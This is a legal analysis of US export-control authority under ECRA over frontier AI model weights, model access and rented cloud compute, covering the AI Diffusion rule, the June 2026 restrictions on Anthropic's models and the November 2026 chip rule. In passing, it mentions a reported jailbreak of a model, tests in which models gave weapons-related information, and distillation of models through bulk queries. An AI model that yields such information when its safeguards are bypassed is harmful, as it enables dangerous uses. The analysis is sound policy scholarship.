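# Commerce's authority under the Export Control Reform Act over AI model weights and cloud compute

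## What the export control statute covers and what the AI Diffusion rule did

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the federal statute under which the United States controls exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Congress passed it as part of that year's defence authorisation act. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) lists it among US export control laws, alongside the Arms Export Control Act, which covers weapons, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

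In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion rule, which used ECRA for the first time to control exports of the most advanced AI models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Commerce also warned cloud companies about training such models for certain foreign customers. Lawyers disagreed about whether the statute authorized these steps. Commerce repealed the rule in November 2026, but a later administration could try the same thing under the same statute.

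### From statute to licence

ECRA gives its powers to the President and directs him to use them mainly through the Secretary of Commerce. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR include the Commerce Control List, where every entry has a code called an ECCN. The code's first digit gives the field (3 for electronics, 4 for computers), and its letter gives the kind of product (A for equipment, D for software, E for technology).

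An exporter finds the list entry that describes the product, notes the reason for control, and checks whether that reason applies to the destination country. If it does, the exporter needs a licence from BIS unless a licence exception applies. BIS decides applications under a stated policy, such as a presumption of approval or denial. It also imposes end-use controls, which require a licence based on how a product will be used, regardless of its list entry. Exporting without a required licence can bring civil or criminal penalties.

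The statute's coverage depends on a few definitions at the start of the U.S. Code chapter *Export Control Reform*. An "item" means "a commodity, software, or technology". Congress did not define commodity or software. Technology "includes information, in tangible or intangible form," that is "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item".

An "export" can happen in two ways. The first is "the shipment or transmission of the item out of the United States" by any method, including emailing a file abroad. The second happens inside the United States, when someone releases or transfers an item's technology or source code to a foreign person. BIS calls this a deemed export and treats it as an export to that person's country. Deemed exports do not include transfers of hardware or compiled software.

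Congress defined "item" with the word "means" followed by three things, which reads as a complete list, but it defined "export" and "technology" with "includes", which leaves some room for things not described. Two related terms extend the controls beyond the first shipment. A reexport moves an item from one foreign country to another, or releases technology or source code to a foreign person abroad. An in-country transfer changes the end use or end user within one foreign country. A company incorporated in the United States is not a foreign person, even if its parent company is in Beijing.

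Congress then granted two main powers, in the section of the U.S. Code titled *Authority of the President*. Under one, the President "shall control" the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items, whether the person moving them is American or foreign. This power applies "without regard to the nature of the underlying transaction", so it covers gifts and transfers between two offices of the same company as well as sales. But it applies only when an item is exported, reexported or transferred.

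The other power is over what US persons do, anywhere in the world, and it needs no item at all. It is much narrower in subject. The activity must relate to one of six things:

- nuclear explosive devices
- missiles
- chemical or biological weapons
- whole plants for making chemical weapons precursors
- foreign maritime nuclear projects
- foreign military, security or intelligence services

Congress last expanded the list in December 2022, when it added security services to the final entry. The list does not include AI or cloud computing. As written, the power over activities therefore does not cover an American company that helps an ordinary commercial firm in China train a model, unless the work relates to something on the list.

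### What BIS required in January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, generally called the AI Diffusion rule, on January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. BIS had already restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and to a longer list of countries a year later. Chinese companies responded by buying through subsidiaries in countries that the controls did not cover, and BIS gave this as a reason for extending them. The new rule required a licence to send the most advanced chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed that requirement depending on the destination.

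BIS measured quantities of chips in total processing performance (TPP), a score for how much arithmetic a chip can do. The main threshold for control was a TPP of 4,800.

| Destination | Advanced chips | Closed weights above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| United States and 18 listed partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | Licence exception for companies based in the group, mostly on certification | Licence exception for companies based in the group |
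| Most other countries | Exception for small orders; then presumption of approval up to a national cap; then denial | Presumption of denial, with an exception for companies based in the listed countries that store the weights securely |
| Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China | Presumption of denial, as before | Presumption of denial |

The cap for each country in the middle tier was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. That is about 165,000 chips that just meet the threshold, or far fewer of the faster chips that large data centres buy. Data centre operators that passed a security review could get much larger allowances of their own.

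BIS created a new entry on the control list, ECCN 4E091, for model weights. It covered the parameters (any values learned during training) of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. The E in the number means that BIS classified weights as technology rather than software, which bears on the legal dispute. BIS used the number of operations as a rough proxy for capability. Models below this threshold were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so BIS thought controlling them would be pointless.

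The technical notes explain how to count training operations. For a single network layer with *N* learned parameters, running one piece of training data forward takes 2*N* operations and working backward to adjust the parameters takes another 4*N*, so training on *D* pieces of data takes 6*ND* operations. By that formula, a model with a trillion parameters reaches 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion pieces of data, which for a language model are fragments of words. The total also included later fine-tuning and, in some cases, the operations another model used to generate the training data. Without the provision on generated data, a developer could have moved much of the computation into a separate model and stayed under the threshold.

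Published weights were exempt. BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks for now. The exemption also covered modified versions of published models, as long as the extra training stayed within a limit. 4E091 also excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model, so the release of a stronger open model could shrink the control on closed ones. BIS added no restriction on using a model through an app or a programming interface. It wanted to control where the weights were stored while customers abroad kept using the models remotely.

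The control also covered weights made outside the United States, through a foreign direct product rule, which brings foreign-made goods under US law because American technology helped to make them. Suppose a French company trains a model above the threshold in France, on chips made in Taiwan with American tools. The chips are subject to the EAR because of the tools. BIS treated such chips as a "major component" of the plant that produced the weights, which made the weights subject to the EAR too. US jurisdiction over the weights depends on every one of these steps. To send its unpublished weights to a Brazilian firm, the French company would need a US licence, with a presumption of denial.

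BIS placed lighter demands on cloud companies. It added a twenty-eighth item to the EAR's list of "red flags", warning signs that should make an exporter ask questions. Red Flag 28 concerned infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the rental of raw computing power. A provider helping to train a 4E091 model for a company headquartered outside the listed countries was to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights. If so, the provider was to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. BIS warned that a provider might otherwise be aiding and abetting a violation.

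In the preamble, BIS relied for its legal authority on section 4812, which contains the two powers described above, and on section 4813(a)(1) to (16), which lets Commerce keep a control list, require licences, prohibit unauthorised exports and take other action necessary to carry out the statute. It cited section 4821(a) for issuing the rule without advance notice and comment. Earlier in the preamble, it quoted the policy statement in section 4811, in which Congress called for controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only so far as necessary. The preamble does not cite section 4817, the provision on "emerging and foundational technologies", which might seem the obvious basis for a control on AI models. The formal authority lines in the regulations cite the whole chapter, as they usually do.

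### From publication to repeal

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, two days before its publication, but BIS gave companies until May 15 to comply with most of it. BIS explained in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that it made the licence exceptions available immediately so that companies able to move quickly could use them.

On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, the new administration issued a press release announcing the rule's "rescission" and told enforcement officials not to apply it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reported that BIS planned to formalise the rescission later in the Federal Register and issue a replacement at some point. The 2025 regulatory agenda listed the repeal as still planned (Federal Register record for Bureau of Industry and Security,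 2025), and the rule's text remained in the Code of Federal Regulations.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, to look at the announcement. GAO responded with *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision dated May 12, 2026, about a year after the press release. Commerce had told GAO that it had only "initiated" a rescission. The PDF version of the release used that word, while the web version used "announced". GAO accepted that the repeal itself was unfinished, so the AI Diffusion rule "remains legally in effect".

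GAO concluded, however, that Commerce's policy of not enforcing the AI Diffusion rule was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of GAO before the rule can take effect, and Congress then has a chance to strike it down. Commerce argued that the policy was not a rule because it only told the public how Commerce would use its discretion. GAO accepted that agencies may set enforcement priorities, but found that Commerce had suspended an entire regulation for everyone, with no further step needed before the suspension applied. Commerce had also told GAO that the decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which made it hard to present as a purely internal matter.

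GAO could not make Commerce enforce anything, so the practical effect was small. But a company that exported covered weights in early 2026 without a licence or an exception would still have broken a regulation that BIS had told its officers not to enforce.

The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the AI Diffusion rule on November 19, 2026, eighteen months after the press release. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau rescinded the worldwide licence requirement and the rule's other regulatory changes, and stated that the rule had never been enforced. The same document introduced new controls on chips for overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

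The May 2025 announcement did not repeal the AI Diffusion rule, but it is easily mistaken for the repeal because the press release had the word "rescission" in its heading. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, labelled the rule "now defunct" while it was still on the books. The error was harmless for most business purposes because nobody was enforcing the rule, but it leads to the wrong answer about what the law required between May 2025 and November 2026.

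BIS never enforced the rule, so no penalty or refused licence under it tested its legal basis. That basis depends on two questions about ECRA's power over items. The first is whether a file of weights or an hour of computing time counts as an item. The second is whether letting a customer abroad use a model or rent a chip, without sending them a copy of anything, counts as an export.

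## Whether model weights, and the use of a model, can be controlled as exports

Commerce can require a licence to send closed weights abroad if each step of the following argument holds. ECRA covers software and technology, and a file of weights must be one or the other. The exemption for published material does not apply, because a developer that keeps its weights private has not published them. Sending a copy to another country is an export. Keeping the most capable models away from hostile governments is the kind of purpose for which Congress passed the statute.

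Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, a note in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that ECRA covers a lot of commercial AI because AI has both civilian and military uses and Congress drafted the act broadly. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, on the legal website Lawfare, calls weights "the cleanest fit" for export controls. But in 2024 Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that BIS "lacks the clear legal authority to control the export of AI systems", according to WTTL's *AI Export Controls Act Clears House Committee*.

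### Technology or software

Weights count as technology only if they are necessary to develop, produce or use some item, and it isn't obvious what that item would be.

The best candidate for the item that requires the weights is probably the program that runs them. It is software, which makes it an item, and it does nothing useful until someone loads the weights. One objection is that such programs are generic and run with any compatible weights, but this is weaker if the item is a particular AI system, which cannot run on anyone else's weights. BIS also has some discretion, because Congress left the definition of technology open-ended. The model itself is a weaker candidate. It is little more than its weights and a fairly short program that runs them, so saying that the weights are necessary for using it is nearly circular. Something dangerous that the model helps a person make, such as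 malware, is also a weaker candidate, because people write malware without AI and the weights are therefore hardly necessary.

Weights might instead be software. The EAR define software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions. A weights file contains only numbers for a separate program to multiply, not instructions. But those numbers determine what the system does, as instructions do in ordinary software.

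Whether weights are software or technology makes no difference when a copy is sent abroad, since both are items, but it matters a great deal inside the United States. The deemed export rule, as reproduced in Syfert's *15 C.F.R. § 734.13*, covers technology and source code but not object code, the compiled form of a program that people can't easily read. If weights are software, they look much more like object code than source code, and a company could show them to a foreign employee in California without a licence. BIS gave its entry for weights the letter E, for technology, which made the deemed export rule apply to them.

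### Publication and policy

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, discusses the Anthropic models that Commerce restricted in June 2026. It suggests that Anthropic could plausibly have relied on the exemption for published software. This seems doubtful for the weights, because Anthropic had let the public use Fable 5 without giving them a copy of it.

The policy step is easier for Commerce. In its statement of policy in the U.S. Code, Congress called for controls on core technologies "capable of being used to pose a serious national security threat". In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security relied on an intelligence assessment that AI models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyberattacks. But Congress also wrote that unilateral controls are generally less effective when foreign suppliers offer the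 same items, and that the government should limit such controls to protecting specific security and foreign policy interests.

Cremean thinks many controls on AI software would fail for roughly that reason, because foreign developers can build on open models and thieves can copy code. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser 2026) points out that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, the day after the government restricted Anthropic's models. These are good reasons to keep a control narrow, but they don't take weights outside the statute, because whether a control is wise doesn't determine whether it is an export control.

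### The separate procedure for emerging technologies

Congress wrote a special procedure into ECRA for technologies that are too new to be on the control list. The U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* (section 4817) directs the President to set up a continuing process in which several departments identify technologies "essential to the national security of the United States". The process includes a public comment period. The departments must consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit the technology's spread abroad. Commerce then sets controls on the technologies identified.

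Frontier AI weights look like a clear example of an emerging technology, yet BIS controlled them in January 2025 without citing section 4817 or taking comments first. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), written a month after ECRA became law, reads the section as effectively requiring BIS to lead the process it sets out. A challenger could argue that BIS therefore had to use that process for AI weights, because the duty means little if BIS can skip it whenever it likes.

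BIS can reply that section 4813 gives Commerce a general power to keep a control list, and that Congress did not make that power depend on section 4817. It can also reply that the weights fell outside section 4817 as soon as BIS listed them. Section 4817 excludes most of what US foreign investment law already calls a "critical technology", and that category includes items on the control list for reasons of regional stability. Hogan Lovells noted that BIS put the licence requirement for weights among its regional stability controls.

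The second reply is circular, since BIS avoids the procedure by choosing a different reason for control. The first is better because BIS had used the regional stability heading for advanced AI chips since 2022, and ECRA does not expressly make section 4817 the only way to add a new technology to the list. The analysis changes if Commerce relies on section 4817 itself, as it did in June 2026.

### Weights trained in another country

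Section 4812 covers items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", a phrase Congress did not define. BIS has long extended it to some foreign goods, such as chips made with American tools, through its direct product rules.

The AI Diffusion rule went further and treated the chips as part of the factory that makes the weights. In the regulatory text that AGORA reproduces, BIS also claimed authority over weights that someone had only modified abroad, for instance by fine-tuning or by quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save space).

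Describing weights as a "direct product" of chips has some basis, because training produces a file and the chips do the physical work. But the description is strained, because data, code and researchers also contribute to a model. Chips are also general-purpose machines, so by the same reasoning BIS could claim a film that a French studio rendered on controlled chips, or a drug that a Swiss company designed with them. BIS avoided such results by applying the rule only to weights above its threshold, but it chose that limit itself, and the next administration could move it. Cremean treats the foreign direct product rule as an established part of ECRA's reach overseas. That is true for chips, but applying the rule to weights is the weakest part of the claim to authority.

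### What the ENFORCE Act would have added

McCaul and three colleagues from both parties introduced the ENFORCE Act on May 8, 2024, eight months before the AI Diffusion rule. The bill, reproduced in AGORA's *ENFORCE Act* (2024), would have amended ECRA in several ways.

The bill defined an AI system as any software or hardware implementation of AI, "including artificial intelligence model weights", which would have ended the argument over labels. It would have given the President power over "covered" systems, meaning those that could pose a serious security risk, for example by making it much easier to build a biological weapon, automating cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. A developer's safeguards would not have exempted a model from this definition. Commerce would have had a year to replace the definition with its own.

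The bill's larger change was to the power to control what US persons do. Under ECRA, that power covers weapons and a few related subjects. The bill would have added activities relating to covered AI systems and let the President require a licence for "the performance of services" relating to those systems. An American company that answers a foreign customer's prompts is performing a service, so Commerce could have controlled access to a covered model without treating that access as an export.

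The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 3 on May 22, 2024. LegiScan's *ENFORCE Act* (2024) shows no action after that vote, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

McCaul's statement supports the argument that ECRA doesn't cover AI, but it is one chairman's opinion, given six years after an earlier Congress passed the law. The bill doesn't prove that ECRA excludes AI either, since legislators also propose bills to remove doubt. It is better evidence about services than about weights, because it would have created a power over services that the present text lacks, while for weights it would have clarified words that arguably covered them already.

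### A file, an employee and a prompt

Suppose that Commerce requires a licence to export a company's closed weights to France.

The company exports the weights when it sends the file to a data centre outside Paris, whether the weights are technology or software. Under certain conditions, an exception covers files that stay encrypted from end to end, so the company might not need the licence until it gives someone in France the means to decrypt the file.

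In the next case, a French engineer with a temporary work visa opens the same file at the company's office in California. Nothing leaves the country, so Commerce has to show a release. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that "reveals" technology or source code, or when someone passes these on in speech or writing. If the weights are technology, the numbers in the file are what the control protects, and an engineer who can open the file has them, even though looking at billions of numbers on a screen would teach the engineer very little. Harvard Law Review accepts that access to weights is probably a release. If the weights are software, the company has a good argument that it needs no licence. It also needs none if the engineer is a permanent resident of the United States, because permanent residents aren't foreign persons under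 the EAR.

Finally, someone in Paris types a prompt into the company's website and gets an answer. The weights stay on an American server, and the user never sees them. Only the answer leaves the country, so the question is whether the answer is technology.

A model's output could sometimes be controlled as an export. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that whether information is controlled depends on what it is for, regardless of whether an engineer or an AI model wrote it. The article describes tests by the Law Reform Institute, which worked with an expert on the separate regulations for weapons exports. The testers asked models from four leading US developers direct questions about several kinds of weapon, without trying to get around the safeguards. Every model produced information that those regulations would probably control in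 at least one category. Nobody built anything to check whether the answers were right. The tests did not cover the EAR, but the two sets of rules define controlled information in similar ways.

On this view, the developer is the exporter because it decides who can use the model, and it may be liable for civil penalties even if a user tricked the model into answering. The exemption for published information would often apply, since models repeat much of what is on the internet, but it wouldn't cover a new combination of facts that the model worked out for one user. Rozenshtein agrees that the definition of technology "arguably" covers some outputs, such as those that help someone build or use controlled hacking tools.

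This argument covers only some answers. If the person in Paris asks for a recipe or a contract summary, the reply is not technology for any controlled item, so the company has exported nothing that needs a licence. To control all foreign use of a model, Commerce needs a theory under which access itself is an export, whatever the user asks.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

Commerce acted on such a theory in June 2026. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, which had the same underlying abilities and was intended for governments and selected companies. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without a public rule. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access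 to either model in any country. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Rozenshtein describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The immediate cause was a reported jailbreak, a way around the safeguards in Fable 5. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that the jailbreak exposed a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

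Rozenshtein noted that the ban covered people whom Anthropic might have needed to fix the problem. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that as much as 70 percent of technical staff at leading labs are foreign-born, and conclude that the ban locked out most of the labs' engineers. That conclusion is too strong, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents.

Commerce cited two main provisions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. One was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of "military-intelligence" use. The other was section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies.

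Neither the military-intelligence rule nor section 4817(b)(1) fits the letter well. The military-intelligence rule concerns a short list of countries that includes China and Russia, but the letter applied equally to people outside those countries with no military role, such as a Canadian nurse. Commerce's best answer is that the rule also covers diversion, and a user anywhere might pass on what the model provides. That could justify a wide control, though Harvard Law Review found no explanation in the letter of which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. Section 4817(b)(1) has no such list of countries, and it lets Commerce impose an interim control by informing a single company, but only for technology that the departments have already identified through the process described above.

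In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process and, if not, what allowed it to skip that process. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. His answer is reasonable if the control rested on the military-intelligence rule alone, but it is hard to reconcile with the text of section 4817 if the control rested on that section.

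Even with a sound basis for the licence requirement, Commerce still needed an export. Harvard Law Review argues that a prompt and a reply release nothing. A person using Fable 5 sees no weights, source code or description of the model's architecture. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. Rozenshtein takes a similar but more cautious view. He finds it "far from clear" that remote use is an export, and points out that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 because export controls had not traditionally covered such use.

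Commerce could respond by pointing to distillation, in which a rival sends a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The rival gains some of the original model's capabilities without obtaining its weights, and Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese labs do this. Commerce could argue that if the purpose of controlling weights is to keep a capability from spreading, access that lets a rival extract the capability has the same effect as a release. Some reporting suggested that officials had this in mind. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions an account that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though the account had a single source and Anthropic said that nobody had raised the matter with it.

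Harvard Law Review answers the distillation argument with a comparison to object code. A skilled engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the EAR don't treat showing object code to a foreign person in the United States as a deemed export. This is a good answer for users in the United States but a weaker one for users abroad, because sending object code overseas is an export. For users abroad, the better answer is that the company sends no part of the model. Distillation also takes a huge number of queries and produces a different set of weights. It might justify limiting bulk use by suspected competitors, but it is a poor reason to treat a single query from abroad as a release of the model.

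Commerce could instead have relied on the danger of the models' outputs. Rozenshtein thinks a ban on all foreign access would then have to be a precaution, justified only if Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute. But Commerce named the two models in its letter without identifying any outputs, or any controlled items that those outputs would help someone make.

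ECCN 4E091, the control-list entry for closed weights, was unenforced but still law when Lutnick signed the letter. BIS removed it only with the November 2026 repeal (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Both legal commentaries date the repeal too early. The Harvard Law Review commentary assumes that Commerce could not have used the entry because BIS had rescinded it in May 2025, and Rozenshtein writes that President Trump rescinded the AI Diffusion rule immediately on returning to office.

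The mistake does not weaken the argument about release. If Commerce had revived 4E091, it could have required a licence to send abroad any weights above the training threshold. But it would still have had to explain why using a model is an export, and BIS had chosen not to control remote use when it wrote the entry.

Commerce lifted the requirement in two steps. On June 26 it allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved entities without a licence, after the company promised to work with the government on protocols and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the rest. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his letter, which said a licence was "no longer required" for exports of either model, "including deemed export". Commerce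 did not concede in that wording that it had lacked the power to impose the requirement.

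## Whether renting computing power can be controlled as an export

A company in Shenzhen that cannot buy advanced AI chips can rent time on them. It sends its code and data to a data centre in another country, which runs the code and returns the results over the internet. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to ship such chips to any company headquartered in China, even to its offices elsewhere. But that control depends on who receives the chips, and a company that only rents time on them does not receive them.

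*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a paper by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites reports that Chinese companies could rent computing power equivalent to 670,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That would increase China's total access to advanced AI computing by about 60 percent.

### What BIS told cloud companies

BIS first took a position on cloud computing in an advisory opinion, a letter that answers one party's question about how the EAR apply. BIS (2009) concluded that renting out computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. Sending the customer unpublished software or technical manuals would still be an export. BIS also concluded that the provider is not the exporter of results that a foreign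 customer takes abroad.

In 2011 BIS applied the same reasoning to deemed exports. Since the provider is not the exporter of its customers' data, it makes no deemed export when a foreign administrator on its staff sees that data. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS also found no export of software when customers run it on the provider's server without downloading it, but warned that there might be an export of technology. DeButts (2014), a lawyer writing for the industry, thought this third opinion completed BIS's explanation of how cloud companies could serve foreign customers without a licence.

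Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* objected that a foreigner who runs Photoshop on an American server uses it exactly as if it were installed at home. That is true, and it also applies to chips, since a tenant can train the same model on a rented H100 as on one it owns. But Congress defined an export by what happens to the item, not by what the customer gains from it.

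In its October 2023 chip rule, BIS warned that China might get around its controls by renting computing power (IaaS), and said it was still considering a regulatory response. National Law Review takes this as an admission that the chip rules did not cover IaaS. The software industry's trade group, BSA (2023), responded by citing BIS's earlier opinions.

### Why the statute doesn't cover a rental directly

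In the opinions, BIS only interprets its own regulations, and it can change its interpretation. ECRA is a larger difficulty, because in it Congress gave Commerce power over the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items. An hour of computing is not software or technology, and it is hard to call it a commodity, a term the EAR limit to articles, materials and supplies. The chip is an item, but it doesn't move when someone rents it.

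BIS could point out that Congress left the definition of "export" open-ended, but this is a weak basis for controlling rentals. Both of Congress's examples involve something leaving the country or passing to a foreign person, while in a rental the provider keeps the chip and the customer only uses it.

The separate power to control what US persons do applies even when no item is involved, and BIS accepted in 2009 that it can cover cloud services. An American provider that knew its service would directly assist a chemical weapons programme would need a licence, even though the service itself was outside the EAR. But the short list of activities Congress placed under this power doesn't include renting chips to a Chinese online retailer.

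BIS has therefore controlled rentals indirectly, by finding something nearby that the statute does cover.

### Red Flag 28 and the trained weights

In January 2025, BIS addressed the rental of computing power through the model weights it can produce. Its *AI Diffusion Rule* included a warning to cloud providers, Red Flag 28, based on the risk that the finished weights, being digital, would be sent abroad without a licence. If that happened, the provider would have aided and abetted the violation.

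BIS needed the theory of aiding and abetting because it had said in a 2009 opinion that a provider of rented computing capacity does not export the data that result from using that capacity. Trained weights are data of this kind. Red Flag 28 did not change that position, but it made the provider answerable for helping with someone else's export.

Faegre Drinker (2025) describes the case BIS seems to have had in mind, in which a provider in the United States trains a model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company and gives the subsidiary the weights. This transfer is not an export because the subsidiary is not a foreign person. An export occurs later if the subsidiary sends the weights to its parent.

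As a way to control rentals, this had several gaps. A customer exported nothing that BIS had listed if it kept its weights in the United States and used the model remotely, trained below 10^26 operations, or rented chips only to run a finished model. National Law Review interprets the red flag as a presumption that certain cloud services would lead to an illegal export, and so in effect as a restriction on those services. A cautious provider would probably have treated it that way. Legally, though, a red flag is guidance about when to ask questions, and a provider that got a convincing answer could go ahead. The theory also depended on a licence requirement for the weights, which ended when BIS repealed the AI Diffusion rule.

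### The May 2025 policy statement

BIS issued a replacement of sorts on the day it announced the rescission. BIS (2025) listed activities that may need a licence when a company knows that an AI model will serve a military-intelligence or mass-destruction weapons purpose:

- exporting advanced chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train the model for a company headquartered in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau
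- changing the use of chips that a provider already has, so that they train such a model
- supporting the training as a US person, through any contract, service or employment

Only the last of these applies to the rental itself, and it does so whether the data centre is in Ohio or abroad. It is also the soundest of BIS's attempts to control cloud services directly, because it relies on the power over US persons and stays close to the subjects that Congress listed.

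The statement's licence requirement depends on the purpose of the training, so an American provider that trains a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer needs no licence under it. "Knowledge" does include awareness of a high probability, as Hughes Hubbard stressed, and BIS warned companies against deliberately avoiding the facts. Miller & Chevalier thought the statement might let BIS impute knowledge to providers in some cases, now that BIS had told them what Chinese customers could be doing. But BIS wrote only that access to chips "has the potential" to enable these uses. That is a general possibility about all Chinese customers, which is much weaker than a high probability about one of them. If the general possibility were enough, the purpose test would have very little effect.

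BIS also warned that it might add foreign companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named parties, "even where no violation of the EAR occurs". For a data centre operator in Asia that depends on American chips, the risk of being listed may well be a stronger deterrent than the licence requirement.

### The November 2026 control on chips

On November 19, 2026, BIS introduced a control in section 744.24 of the EAR that applies to ordinary commercial customers. It requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips when the party doing so knows that they will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to a company headquartered in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. The same requirement applies if the company is a subsidiary whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. BIS reviews applications case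 by case, and it exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use.

BIS still regulates the movement of chips. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud services but does not entirely overturn it. BIS can keep treating the rental as a service outside the EAR while refusing to let the chips go to a provider that will rent them to a customer it objects to.

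**The threshold.** Morrison Foerster gives the line for significant computing power as 12,000,000 in total processing performance. TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The main server version of the H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

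A cluster of 760 H100s is small by the standards of frontier AI. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, it would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the AI Diffusion rule's threshold for an advanced model. The control therefore covers a lot of mid-sized commercial work. An operator also can't stay under the limit by splitting a customer's computing across several buildings if they are "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share work and data as one facility.

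A chip seller needs a licence only if it knows about the prohibited use at the time of the transaction. If it sells to a Norwegian operator that has no Chinese customers and shows no sign of gaining any, it has done nothing wrong if the operator takes one on a year later. A seller with good reason to expect such customers can't avoid the requirement by not asking. Building a covered American chip into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid it either, because the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content is unavailable.

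When an operator takes on a Chinese customer above the threshold after the chips have arrived, the operator needs a licence, even if it was not a party to the original sale. The statute gives BIS some support, because an in-country transfer includes a change in an item's end use. An operator could reply that the use has not changed, because the chips are still used for a rental business. It could also cite the 2014 opinion, in which BIS said that no reexport of software takes place when government users abroad run it on a private company's cloud storefront, and treated the remote user as not having received the item. BIS's better argument is that "end use" can reasonably mean what work the chips do and for whom, regardless of who owns them. The question is close, and no court has decided it.

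**Existing data centres.** The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also told operators that already served such companies above the threshold to get a licence within 90 days of the effective date, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". This part of the rule has the weakest statutory basis, because the chips are already in place, the customer is the same, and nothing is exported or transferred on the ninetieth day. The sanction seems to reflect that difficulty, since BIS threatened to restrict future exports but did not say that continuing to serve these customers would itself be a violation. BIS has wide power over future exports, so the threat may work even if the licence requirement has no clear legal basis.

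The rule also makes a series of assertions about the legal status of earlier data centre deployments that gave these companies remote access. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable". The record makes it hard to argue that such deployments generally needed a licence before November 2026. In the 2009 opinion, BIS told providers that rentals were outside the EAR, and Wiley writes that US controls did not previously bar data centres from offering this kind of access. Greenberg Traurig reports that, as recently as May 2026, BIS told bona fide data centre operators they could keep using chips they already had, until further notice, if they otherwise complied with the EAR. Some past deployments may still have been illegal for other reasons, for example if the nominal buyer was a front for a Chinese company or the seller knew of a military-intelligence use.

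### The authority for the rule

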